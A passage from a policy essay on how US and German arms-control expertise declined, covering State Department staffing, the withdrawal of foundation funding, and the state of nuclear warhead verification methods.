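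An article in the Foreign Service's own magazine, The Foreign Service Journal (2008), made the same complaint and urged the department to change its career structure to reward expertise in subjects as well as regions. Official policy mostly favored breadth. Linda Taglialatela, from the department's personnel bureau, told Akaka that officers hoping for senior rank had to show a wide range of experience, with the aim of becoming "true generalists". She thought this would encourage some of them to try a tour in the T bureaus. That is possible, but a single tour would not be enough to make them specialists.

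McNerney admitted that many of the bureau's Foreign Service vacancies "just go unfilled", and that she tried to turn them into short-term jobs so that somebody would do the work. She said that if the Foreign Service would not offer its officers better incentives, the department should consider giving the posts to civil servants. Because she was defending the reorganisation, her account is stronger evidence than that of its critics. The department was reserving jobs for diplomats who did not want them, while civil servants in the same bureaus had fewer and fewer jobs to be promoted into.

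### Scientists on short contracts

Physicists, chemists and engineers were harder to recruit than policy staff because employers outside government competed for them. Wulf told the senators that the department was scaling back its efforts to recruit scientists and relying increasingly on other departments for technical knowledge. He said that expertise on safeguards, the IAEA's checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, "continues to dwindle".

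The bureau's unstable leadership was part of the reason. In less than five years, Semmel worked under five assistant secretaries, three of them acting. When he left in December 2007, all four people in the bureau's front office held acting or temporary positions. Leaders in such positions have little influence over budgets. Semmel recalled that the bureau won some policy fights but "rarely prevailed" when it asked for money or for authority to fill key posts.

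So the offices used interns, visiting scholars, retired officials and contractors, who in at least one office outnumbered the career staff. Some came on fellowships that placed specialists in government offices for a fixed term. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran one that brought in scientists for a year or two, and McNerney's bureau had about 20 per cent of all the department's fellows. Another, the Jefferson Science Fellowships, brought five to ten academics a year to the whole department. These academics returned to their universities after a year but stayed on as consultants for four or five more.

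McNerney saw these arrangements as a strength because fellows brought in current scientific knowledge and interns sometimes came back as permanent staff. When two senior ambassadors, Don Mahley and Mike Guhin, retired, the bureau hired them back on contract to keep their experience. She also sent a young official to Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, for two months to learn some of the technical work.

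These temporary hires gave the bureau skill only for as long as their contracts lasted. A fellow who has just learned how the department prepares for a treaty conference leaves before the next one, and a retired ambassador on contract will not stay long either. The bureau had enough applicants but lacked permanent jobs to put them in and senior jobs for them to move up to. McNerney said that when it advertised a single entry-level post for Presidential Management Fellows, a government scheme for recent graduates, a fifth of all the fellows in the scheme applied.

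Semmel wanted the department to revive something like its old Foreign Service Reserve, which had let it recruit people whose skills the normal examinations missed. Wulf and colleagues asked for special authority to hire technically competent people and to draw on retired officers. McNerney also thought the ordinary hiring rules were too cumbersome for such experts.

### The 2005 merger and the department's reply

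The former officials said that the 2005 merger had worsened a gradual loss of specialists. By Semmel's account, the merged bureau had about 16 per cent fewer permanent staff than the two old bureaus combined, despite having two new offices, one for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction and one for intercepting shipments. The department cut one existing office nearly in half while adding to its duties. Experienced people retired early or found work elsewhere, taking their expertise with them, particularly in multilateral diplomacy.

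Some of the task force's own members were among the specialists who left. Rust had served for more than 35 years, 29 of them on nuclear non-proliferation. Linda Gallini, who had headed offices dealing with the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left in 2006 after 30 years at ACDA and State. Allan Krass, a physicist, left in 2005 after ten. Some may have been ready to retire anyway. Rust and Gallini both became consultants to Brookhaven National Laboratory, so the country kept their expertise, but the State Department had it only when it asked.

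Rust blamed politics as well as structure. The panel that ran the merger chose people from outside the bureaus' career civil service to lead five of the 12 new offices, passing over some career staff with more than 20 years' experience. None of the three women who had led offices in the old bureaus was among the acting directors named that September. An official involved told *The Washington Post* that some career staff had lost influence because they were seen as "disloyal". Taglialatela told the senators under oath that the merger had broken no law and no rule on merit. She also confirmed that the head of the new terrorism office had sent out an informal job advertisement listing loyalty to President Bush and Secretary Rice as a qualification. The department made him withdraw it.

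Taglialatela, answering for the department, said that the merger had eliminated no positions. Four went to the bureau for political and military affairs and the rest to the verification bureau, which grew, so Semmel's 16 per cent reflects transfers rather than cuts. But she added that the department had received no extra resources since 2004 and had been taking posts from its bureaus at home to staff embassies in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. The merged bureau had therefore lost posts for reasons unrelated to arms control, though McNerney said it had suffered less than most bureaus.

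The department's two other statistics prove less than they seem to:

- **Attrition.** About 8 per cent of the department's civil servants left each year, against 12 per cent in the government as a whole, and Taglialatela said that the T bureaus were close to the department's average. She had no figures for the old bureaus between 1999 and 2005, so nobody could say whether things had got better or worse. An 8 per cent rate, kept up for three years, also means that more than a fifth of the staff have gone. And a rate counts heads: if a graduate replaces a Gallini, the office is no smaller.
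- **Vacancies.** McNerney reported that 12 per cent of posts were empty just before the merger and 8 per cent in 2008. Such a rate falls when an office fills a job, but it also falls when a department takes away an empty one, or when a manager turns it into a short-term post, as McNerney said she did.

The two sides agreed about the longer trend. McNerney said that some of the bureau's best managers would be gone within five or six years, and that there were too few mid-career staff to replace them because the bureau had hired fewer people in an earlier period. Specialists had also moved to better-paid jobs at the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence, although she said that some regretted it. Like the task force, she wanted more senior executive posts, so that young officials could see a path to that rank.

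Wulf and McNerney disagreed about what to do with the institution. Wulf wanted an independent agency with its own personnel system. He said he had spent perhaps a tenth of his time at ACDA keeping his superiors informed, and about 40 per cent at State. Neither had survey data on what the staff wanted. McNerney was ready to bet that most would rather stay at State, while Wulf, who kept in touch with many of them, said he had never seen "a more dispirited bunch of people".

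One of the department's remedies was a scheme, begun in 2006, that let mid-level civil servants swap jobs with colleagues in other bureaus. Taglialatela explained that they grew restless watching the diplomats at the next desk move on. The scheme may have kept some specialists in the department, but it did so by moving them out of their subject, which would have made them more like diplomats. She recognised that it suited technical bureaus badly and suggested limiting swaps to the T bureaus.

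That July, Reif concluded that the reorganisation and the department's older bias towards regional work had caused the loss. The hearings support his conclusion and point to a third cause, the war in Iraq. Undoing the merger would have addressed only the first of these causes.

### From fourteen to four, and the layoffs of 2025

The bureaus did recruit again. Frank Rose, the assistant secretary for arms control until 2017, said he had tried to rebuild the staff who worked on strategic weapons, especially by hiring younger people. Most of that work was undone within two years. In mid-2019, Borger reported in the *Guardian* article *US arms control office critically understaffed under Trump, experts say* that the Office of Strategic Stability and Deterrence Affairs had shrunk from 14 people at the start of the Trump administration to four. The office's main job was to carry out the INF Treaty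 and New START and to coordinate the other agencies involved.

The figures came from former members of the office and cover only that office, but its staff would have been needed first for a new negotiation with Russia. Pranay Vaddi, who had worked there, said that most of the staff had left at the end of 2018. By then President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, and his national security adviser was John Bolton, a lifelong opponent of such agreements. Most of the experts Borger consulted attributed the departures to deliberate policy rather than neglect.

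People who had joined to carry out treaties left as their government was withdrawing from those treaties. Stalled promotion cannot explain the exodus, since chances to advance had been limited for more than a decade. The earlier failure to build a deep career staff probably made the damage worse, because the office had only 14 people to lose. "You don't grow these people overnight," Rose said.

In July 2025 the State Department laid off roughly 1,350 people, including the whole Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most important arms control treaty with worldwide membership, thus lost specialists less than a year before its 2026 review conference. Officials had warned Kimball that spring that cuts and retirements could deprive senior decision-makers of the expertise they depend on. Schwartz and Wier, who defended the merger of the bureaus in their article for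 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), conceded that the staff had been through "box-shifting turmoil" several times in three decades and that indiscriminate cuts elsewhere in government made this round more worrying.

### How long rebuilding takes

Simple arithmetic shows why an office loses experts so much faster than it regains them. Suppose that an office has N experts, that a share q of them leaves each year (the attrition rate), and that it hires h new ones a year. Next year it will have:

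(1 − q) × N + h

The number of experts, N, stops changing when yearly hires, h, equal yearly departures, q × N, where q is the share of experts who leave each year. The office therefore settles at h/q experts, whatever number it started with. An office that loses 10 per cent of its experts a year will drift towards 20 if it hires two people a year, and towards 10 if it hires one.

If the office hired nobody while it shrank from 14 people to four in two years, it lost about 47 per cent of its staff a year, since keeping 53 per cent each year for two years leaves four of 14. If it hired one person a year, the loss rate was about 57 per cent, which would have left seven people after the first year and four after the second, counting the new hires. These rates are averages, as most of the departures came at once. At the 8 per cent rate that the department reported in 2008, an office of 14 that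 hired nobody would still have had about 12 people after two years.

The table shows how long the same office would need to get back from four to 14. The rates and hiring figures are illustrative because the department has not published them for this office.

| Attrition rate | Hires a year | Level at which the office settles | Time from 4 back to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 | 25 | 7 to 8 years |
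| 10% | 1 | 10 | Never |
| 10% | 2 | 20 | 9 to 10 years |
| 10% | 3 | 30 | 4 to 5 years |
| 15% | 2 | 13 | Never |

With 10 per cent attrition and two hires a year, an office that lost ten people in two years needs more than nine years to replace them, which is longer than two presidential terms. If poor career prospects raise attrition from 10 to 15 per cent, two hires a year never bring the office back to 14 people (last row).

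The formula is also too optimistic because it counts newcomers as experts from their first day. Suppose the job takes five years to learn. In an office of 20 that each year loses 10 per cent of its staff and hires two people, only about 12 would have been there that long, so the office would never again have 14 experienced people. The formula also ignores how much newcomers learn from colleagues. Under the formula, a team starting from nothing needs between 11 and 12 years to reach 14 people, only about two years more than a team starting from four. In reality the four could teach the newcomers, while a team rebuilt after the department abolished it would have nobody to do so.

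Keeping an office fully staffed is much easier than rebuilding it. With 10 per cent annual attrition, an office of 14 experts needs seven hires every five years. But in some years there will be no treaty to negotiate, and the new staff will seem to have little to do, as the inspectors found in the arms control bureau in 2004. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) compared arms control specialists to military officers, whom the armed forces recruit, train and keep whether or not there is a war. It recommended that the department do the same for its specialists, whether talks were "active or in a lull", and keep enough senior executive posts open for them to aim for.

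## How universities and think tanks lost funders and students

The science fellows and young specialists who passed through the State Department had trained elsewhere first, usually at a university. Universities and think tanks also employed people who had left government. In the United States, private foundations paid for much of their arms control work. Only a handful of foundations funded the field at any time, so a few boards of trustees could enlarge or shrink it.

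### What the foundations paid for

Krepon recalls in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that arms control had no theory until scholars, mostly at universities, developed one at the start of the Kennedy administration. The Ford Foundation helped early on by funding a study group at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

A decade later Ford began funding permanent centres. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had served on a disarmament committee under President Eisenhower, feared that the experts of the Second World War generation would retire without successors. McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president and a former national security adviser, shared this fear and bypassed the foundation's usual procedures to provide the money. In 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million. Harvard received $3 million of it to set up a centre, and Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT, Stanford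 and an institute in Geneva received grants at about the same time. The Harvard centre supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year and 21 in its second. It hosted more than 400 research fellows over the next quarter of a century.

The MacArthur Foundation started its peace and security programme in 1984. *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater) reports that Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science, thought graduate students would ask established scholars "rude questions". Kennette Benedict, who directed the programme from 1991 to 2005, explains there that many young people had avoided the subject after the Vietnam War. MacArthur therefore paid for fellowships at the major universities and, through the Social Science Research Council, for scholars elsewhere. It also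 gave research and writing grants to journalists, activists and independent analysts.

Ruth Adams, the MacArthur programme's first director, gave out $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years, or about $19 million a year. MacArthur spent roughly the same amount per year on nuclear policy three decades later, when a dollar bought less than half as much, though Adams's programme covered more subjects. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large foundation, also took up nuclear issues in the early 1980s.

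Some of this money supported researchers who later joined the government, and some helped shape policy. Bonnie Jenkins, who did research at Harvard with MacArthur's support, became under secretary of state for arms control, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which Congress created in 1991, the United States paid to dismantle Soviet weapons. Benedict traces the idea to scholars whom MacArthur supported, including the future defence secretaries Ashton Carter and William Perry, and to meetings between experts and Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. She has reason to judge her own grants favourably, but MacArthur had been funding Carter's centre at Harvard since 1984, years before the Soviet collapse created a demand for such a plan.

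### Other subjects after 1991

When the Cold War ended, the Ford Foundation turned to education and social justice at home. The W. Alton Jones Foundation also left the field in the 1990s. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025), a study based on more than 40 interviews, attributes both exits to a belief that grants now had few chances to change policy. The MacArthur Foundation stayed, but it also spread its money over migration, refugees and sustainability, and in 2005 it ended its research and writing grants on international security. It also stopped general support for Cornell's Peace Studies Program.

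Funding for security research returned after the attacks of September 2001, but most of it went to subjects other than arms control. The Defense Department's Minerva programme, begun in 2008, spent $15 million to $20 million a year on university social science, and terrorism and insurgency were among its main subjects. The government ended the programme in 2025. Foundations set up by the industrialists Charles and David Koch spent about $25 million on university centres for international security between 2015 and 2019, and favoured scholars who wanted fewer American wars.

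In the United States, funding for the field is better documented than student numbers. Doctoral students probably followed the fellowships, since a student who needs three or four years of support has little choice. But fading public interest could also have reduced student numbers, and the two causes worked together, because a dean has less reason to hire an arms control scholar when fewer students apply.

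Foundations did try to secure long-term commitments from universities. In 1978 the Ford Foundation gave Cornell $500,000 towards an endowment for its Peace Studies Program, and Cornell added $250,000. Cornell also promised to raise more for the endowment and to give the program $30,000 a year, rising over time, on top of the endowment's income. It never made the annual payments, and in 1983 one of its vice presidents conceded in a memorandum that it had not raised the additional endowment either. Later attempts to hold Cornell to the agreement failed, and by then Ford had lost interest in the subject.

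MacArthur had a similar experience in 2002 with its most direct attempt to give technical specialists a career in the field. It offered to pay for new university posts for physicists, biologists and other scientists who would work on security policy, provided each university agreed to keep funding the post after the grant ended. Cornell created a new post, but many other universities used the money for posts they already had.

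The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation made grants on nuclear security from 2008 to 2014. The evaluation it commissioned, ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), describes a programme that was meant to be temporary from the start, though Hewlett had not set an end date. Recipients knew that the money would stop but not when, which makes it hard to offer anyone a permanent job. Onderco instead lists Hewlett among the foundations that left because they could not measure progress.

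### MacArthur's bet on nuclear material

In 2015 MacArthur put much of its money into a few large, time-limited programmes called Big Bets. The nuclear one aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb, and to eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur hoped that by 2025 the world's nuclear treaties and institutions would be more stable, and that by 2030 governments would have negotiated an agreement on the materials. Between October 2014 and June 2020 it made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations.

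These figures come from ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020), which MacArthur commissioned from the consultancy that had assessed Hewlett's programme. The evaluators worked from interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of debates in Congress. They credited the grantees with a large stock of sound policy proposals and with keeping unofficial talks going while official relations worsened. They also found four cases in which grantees had contributed to a country's decisions:

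- the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina
- research money for running American naval submarines on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs
- workable proposals for Japan's surplus plutonium
- plans for long-term storage in Finland

None of this brought the larger goals closer. By 2020 the United States had left the INF Treaty and the nuclear agreement with Iran, and it was leaving the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights. United Nations talks on a treaty to stop production of bomb material had stalled. The evaluators judged the system of nuclear agreements "considerably weaker" than in 2015 and saw no "clear line of sight" to the goals for 2025 and 2030. They could not tell how much of this was due to the political climate, gaps in the strategy or the limits of their data.

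MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop its nuclear grants. Valerie Chang, who headed the nuclear team, said in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the reason was the lack of a clear path to the programme's goals. The foundation spent $30 million on a closing programme from 2021 to 2023. Kalionzes and Schlater, two of its programme officers, wrote that the last payments would be made at the end of 2023 and the last projects would finish in mid-2024. Events inside the foundation may have mattered as much as the evaluation. A new president was reviewing its priorities, and its leading nuclear grantmaker had recently moved to another foundation, so the programme had few defenders.

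### Was the goal or the field at fault?

In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, Daryl Kimball's Arms Control Association called the decision "puzzling" and asked why a board that could not reach one goal did not choose another and fund the work where its grants were succeeding. The association relied on MacArthur for part of its budget, so it was not neutral, but the evaluation partly supports its view. The evaluators had identified opportunities for further work, such as strengthening the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and had suggested ways to fix the strategy. They also reported that when the board shifted money towards defending existing agreements in 2017, the foundation did not significantly change what it expected to achieve. It was still aiming for a global agreement, while its grants could at best slow the loss of older ones.

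The MacArthur Foundation published the findings with a warning that the evaluators had not assessed the wider nuclear field or the grantees' work in general, and that applying the findings more broadly would be a misuse. On this reading, the evaluation is evidence that one goal could not be reached by a set date, but it provides little evidence about whether nuclear policy was still worth funding.

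A better argument for leaving is that foundations can do little when governments are not interested. The MacArthur Foundation wrote that success was "only possible with the right political conditions", and the evaluators agreed that civil society could do little more than advise and host discussions while those conditions were absent. Onderco similarly concluded from his interviews that civil society has "not really" reduced the risk of nuclear use directly, though he thinks it has brought in new people and ideas. A foundation that could spend the same money on climate change or criminal justice, as MacArthur could, may reasonably prefer a field where governments are willing to act.

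Krepon replies that donors in this field "measure success by what happens, not by what doesn't happen", and so miss the bomb tests and thefts that never took place. That is true, but it could justify almost any grant. The early 1990s offer a stronger reply. Nunn and Lugar could act quickly because specialists had already worked on the problem, and those specialists had needed salaries in years when few politicians were asking for their advice. If funders leave until conditions improve, they may find no specialists to fund when they return.

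MacArthur's strategy treated building the field's capacity as one of three ways to reach an agreement on nuclear material. If the foundation had treated training people as a goal in itself, the lack of agreements would have counted less against the programme. It would then have needed to know how many people its grants had trained and how many were still in the field.

### What was left after 2023

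*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, including an average of some $15 million a year from MacArthur between 2014 and 2020. Alexandra Toma had run the Peace and Security Funders Group, a donor association that collects the figures, and was writing to attract new donors. Other sources give higher figures for MacArthur. ORS Impact's total for MacArthur works out to about $17.5 million a year, and Inside Philanthropy mentions around $20 million. MacArthur therefore supplied roughly between a third and two fifths of the money.

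The main newcomer was Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing catastrophic risks. It planned to give about $10 million a year. Toma's forecast for the years after 2023 followed from this:

47 − 15 + 10 = 42 million dollars a year

Her total was a forecast that assumed Longview would give what it planned and no other funder would leave. That November, the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reported that the field had fewer resources since MacArthur left, but its summary gives no total. Carnegie and the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller specialist foundation, were still giving when MacArthur wound down its nuclear grantmaking. Longview was a new donor, but it kept an experienced grantmaker in the field by hiring Carl Robichaud, who leads its nuclear work. He had run nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie for more than ten years,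 according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

Average funding fell only from $47 million to $42 million, but that figure does not show which organisations lost the most. Toma's map of grants shows that MacArthur supported several organisations with few other large donors. She expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The 2024 evaluators, who held 62 interviews over 20 months, found a less severe loss, but MacArthur was still paying grants during the period they studied. It had given $12.8 million of its closing money to ten core organisations to help them find other support. Nearly half of them had secured some replacement funding, and most worried about whether they could continue their work as before.

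Another $5.5 million went to 13 organisations to bring in newcomers, especially young people and those from under-represented groups. Some newcomers published, spoke at events and found jobs. But a few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor. The evaluators also noted that the same people had led the field for decades. The State Department had the same problem in 2008, with plenty of young applicants but few permanent posts.

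### When one funder pays more than half

The Arms Control Association received $400,000 a year from MacArthur in 2021, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget. It had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff, so the grant covered the cost of about three of them. To replace it, the association had to raise a third more from all its other donors together. If one funder supplies a share s of an organisation's income and leaves, the others must increase their giving by

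s / (1 − s)

If a funder that provides a quarter of an organisation's budget leaves, the remaining donors must increase their gifts by 33 per cent to replace the money. The increase is 100 per cent if the funder provided half the budget, and 150 per cent if it provided 60 per cent. Few donors will more than double their gifts at short notice, so the organisation then has to cut staff, and the specialists who leave may not return when funding recovers.

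Relying on one main funder is risky even while that funder is satisfied. If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, an organisation that gets 60 per cent of its income from one funder has the same chance of losing most of its income at once. An organisation with four equal funders that decide independently loses more than half its income only if at least three leave in the same year, a chance of about one in 270. Both organisations lose a tenth of their income a year on average, but the first is much more likely to lose its staff all at once.

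It is optimistic to assume that funders leave independently of one another, since Ford and W. Alton Jones left in the same decade and for much the same reason. Having several funders protects a centre when a new president changes priorities at one foundation, but much less when interest in its subject declines generally. When a funder as large as MacArthur leaves, many organisations approach the same few potential donors at once.

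A dominant funder can also decide what specialists work on. In 2015 Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher asked MacArthur to support the next stage of a project on eliminating nuclear weapons. Its staff told them to study stability with small numbers of weapons instead. Toma describes how a sole funder can keep an organisation on "philanthropic life-support" for years, with enough money to survive but too little to develop. Such an organisation appears to add to the field's capacity but cannot train many people.

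Concentrated funding let Bundy create several university centres quickly, because he did not have to persuade a dozen other donors. Toma herself argues that large grants over several years let organisations take risks and attract talent. But it matters whether organisations use those years to find other income, including in AI safety, where much of the money also comes from a few donors.

### The missing physicists in Germany

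European governments have funded peace research more steadily than the American government has. The results can be seen in Germany, where a review of the whole field, prompted by parliament, covered 18 university and 17 other institutions. The Wissenschaftsrat (Science and Humanities Council), which advises the federal and state governments, carried out the review and published its findings as *Empfehlungen zur Weiterentwicklung der Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* (2019), recommendations for developing research on peace and conflict.

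The council counted 32 professorships at about 20 universities, along with seven master's programmes, and thought the field well staffed by international standards. But in the scientific and technical branch, where Germany had long been an international leader, it found a glaring loss of competence ("eklatanter Kompetenzverlust"). Long-serving experts had retired in recent years, and their universities and institutes had mostly abolished their posts or given them to other subjects. Hardly any younger researchers were available. There were only two professorships in technical peace research, one in Hamburg and a recent one in Darmstadt, plus a fixed-term junior professorship in Aachen and small research groups at two institutes.

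This happened while demand for advice was growing. The German Foreign Office had written to the council that it needed more advice on verification, nuclear and conventional arms control, chemical and biological agents, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The council concluded that German researchers could no longer meet that need. Political scientists had gained professorships in the same years that physicists lost them, so a count of all professorships in the field would have hidden the loss of physicists.

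The council also said short-term money would not repair the damage, because institutions that depend on project grants must study what their funders choose and have little time to draw their results together or prepare for new subjects. It advised the federal and state governments to strengthen at least two existing sites, normally with two permanent senior posts at each, plus fixed-term posts for training younger researchers. It wanted the sites to have close ties to university physics and computer science departments, where the next generation would come from. A motion in the Bundestag, the German parliament, urged the government to follow the recommendations.

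Much of the money that followed was temporary:

- The Foreign Office has paid for a research project in Hamburg in two phases since 2019, according to IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies*. IFSH is the city's institute for peace research and security policy.
- It also paid for four doctoral researchers at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). Each spent at least three months in the ministry, and the first group finished in 2024, as PRIF's *Engage in Dialogue* describes.
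- The German Foundation for Peace Research, which makes small grants across the whole field, received €6 million from the Foreign Office for its endowment between 2020 and 2023. The research ministry added €2.6 million for projects from 2021 to the end of 2026.

The last two sums come from the Wissenschaftsrat's *Umsetzung der Empfehlungen aus der zurückliegenden Evaluation der Deutschen Stiftung Friedensforschung* (2023), its check on whether the government had acted. The foundation could now spend about €1.8 million a year, well above the €1 million minimum the council had recommended. But low interest rates had reduced the foundation's income, and it had been spending some of its capital as a result, so part of the new endowment only filled the gap. The council welcomed the money and asked the government for a lasting solution. An endowment protects researchers if a minister changes his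 or her mind, as Cornell's was meant to protect its scholars if Ford did, but its income still depends on investment returns.

Technical research did gain one new professorship, tied to the Technical University of Darmstadt and with its own research group. It went to the physicist Malte Göttsche, who had been a junior professor of nuclear verification and disarmament at Aachen, according to the German science news service idw. Unless Aachen filled his old post, Germany had no more such specialists than before.

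## What was lost in verification, and what was kept

The physicists whom German universities did not replace had worked on verification, the most technical part of arms control. American verification declined unevenly. Inspectors kept a nearly full schedule under New START until 2020, long after specialists had begun leaving the State Department. Engineers never finished the instruments that a more ambitious treaty would need. The officials who judge compliance lost much of their evidence when inspections stopped, but it is harder to show that they also lost skill.

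### Inspections until 2020

New START gave DTRA's inspectors regular work from February 2011. By mid-2019, the United States and Russia had carried out over 300 inspections between them and exchanged about 18,100 notifications, or about six a day, of events such as a missile leaving its silo.

Each country could make 18 visits a year, so the two together could make 288 in the eight full treaty years to February 2019 and 36 more in the ninth. They had made more than 300 by mid-2019, which means both had used nearly all of their quota.

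An inspection was a spot check. According to GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), ten of each side's 18 visits were to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the team checked only one missile. Suppose that a country had overloaded one missile in ten, and that inspectors picked ten missiles at random over a year. Their chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

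After two years it would be 88 per cent, so a government planning to cheat on that scale had to expect inspectors to catch it.

Both countries paused the visits in spring 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the inspectors never went back. Russia blocked American inspections in August 2022, and the State Department told Congress the following January that this violated the treaty, as ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 5* reports. In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its own in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this left the two countries' strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

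The United States therefore lost its inspections because of a pandemic and a Russian decision, not a shortage of inspectors. It is less clear what happened to the inspectors afterwards, and GAO did not count them. GAO's auditors took DTRA's week-long course on the treaty while preparing their 2023 report, so DTRA had kept up at least some of its teaching. It also escorts international inspectors at American chemical sites, so some of its staff still had treaty work.

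The inspectors certainly lack practice. Anyone who joined DTRA after spring 2020 has never inspected a Russian missile base under New START. If 10 per cent of the experienced inspectors left each year, about 53 per cent would have remained when the treaty expired. The real share could be lower, because military staff change posts every few years.

### What it takes to confirm a warhead

New START's inspectors used their neutron detector to rule warheads out. They did not need to prove that a declared warhead was real, because a country gains nothing by passing off a dummy as a warhead when the dummy counts toward its treaty limit.

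A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would reverse that incentive, because a country could cheat by handing over a dummy and keeping the real weapon. Limits on stored and short-range weapons would also be harder to check than limits on missiles in silos. The United States wants its next agreement with Russia to cover all nuclear weapons, including up to 2,000 Russian short-range ones. GAO points out that warheads are much smaller than missiles and harder for satellites to track, and missiles such as Russia's Iskander can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

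To confirm a warhead, the two sides would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. The host presents the object, normally in a closed container, and inspectors check its serial number, tag or seal against the declared list.
2. Inspectors examine the measuring instrument to make sure that it works as designed and has no hidden function. Specialists call this authentication. The host makes the same checks and also establishes that the instrument is safe near a weapon and will not reveal secrets, which is certification.
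3. The instrument records the neutrons and gamma rays that the object gives off. Uranium-235 gives off few gamma rays, and weak ones, so engineers are also studying "active" methods, which send neutrons or X-rays into the object.
4. The instrument compares the measurement with a standard that the two sides have agreed.
5. It displays only whether the object has passed.
6. Inspectors seal the container, so that nobody can swap the contents before dismantlement.

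The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), written by a committee of outside experts on Congress's orders, describes two kinds of standard for the fourth step. The attribute method tests for an agreed property, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. It gives limited confidence, because a lump of plutonium that was never part of a weapon might pass. Measuring several properties makes cheating harder. The template method compares the object's radiation with a recording from a known warhead of the same type. It can give more confidence, but both sides must first agree that the known warhead is genuine, and they must keep the recording secret.

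Step five calls for an information barrier, a device that processes the measurement internally and shows inspectors only the result. Without one, inspectors could learn how the warhead works, since its radiation depends on its materials and construction. In 1989 American scientists used a gamma-ray detector aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea to measure a warhead on one of its missiles. They found both plutonium and uranium-235, which is more than a treaty inspector would need to know.

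The barrier also hides the evidence inspectors would need to check its result. A host could rig the device to pass every object, and an inspecting country could hide a recorder inside it. Engineers can add protections, but each one gives both sides more to examine.

### Why the methods were still immature

Engineers had built and tested an attribute system and a template system by 2001. Twenty years later, the committee still judged warhead confirmation "not yet mature", meaning no method was ready for inspectors to use, authenticate and certify. Early information barriers relied on electronic encryption, which proved vulnerable to hacking. Researchers then turned to physical methods that scramble a measurement before any computer stores it, but the committee knew of only one such proposal, and nobody had made it fully operational.

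Some newer designs use a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. A simplified version with X-ray images shows the idea. Let T(x) be the image of a genuine warhead at each point x. The host secretly prepares a negative, C − T(x), where C is a constant. The instrument then adds the image of the inspected object, W(x), to the negative:

C − T(x) + W(x)

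If the object matches the genuine warhead, the sum is C everywhere and inspectors see a blank picture. But suppose that the object sits a small distance d out of place. Then W(x) is T(x − d), which is approximately T(x) − d × T′(x), where T′ is the rate at which the image changes. The sum becomes

C − d × T′(x)

If the alignment is slightly off, the result is no longer blank at the edges of the warhead's parts, where the image changes sharply. This would reveal some of the secrets the method should protect. The method also assumes that all warheads of one type are identical, although manufacturing always leaves small differences.

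Safety is another obstacle, because a warhead contains high explosives. American laboratories tested instruments on real weapons in two campaigns between 2011 and 2018. Their staff told GAO they had learned from the work how hard it would be to convince another country that the measurements were safe.

In July 2023 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for this research, rated the third version of the template system at medium maturity and a newer attribute system at low maturity. It judged that the tools for showing an object is not a warhead were largely ready. In 2021 it had estimated that the most ambitious methods might need another five to ten years.

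Nobody had finished a warhead-confirmation system by 1991, so the technology's immaturity doesn't show that engineers forgot how to build one. The United States did lose momentum, however. From 1996 to 2002 it worked with Russia and the IAEA on information barriers, but no inspector has used one under a treaty. GAO reports that nearly all cooperation between American and Russian laboratories has since stopped. The United States has kept up joint research with Britain, Norway and Sweden, though none of them has an arsenal as large as Russia's to inspect.

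American spending on verification research has also been erratic, as GAO's figures for NNSA's two offices show:

| Fiscal year | Early research ($ million) | Later development ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| 2018 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| 2019 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 2020 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| 2022 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 23.7 |

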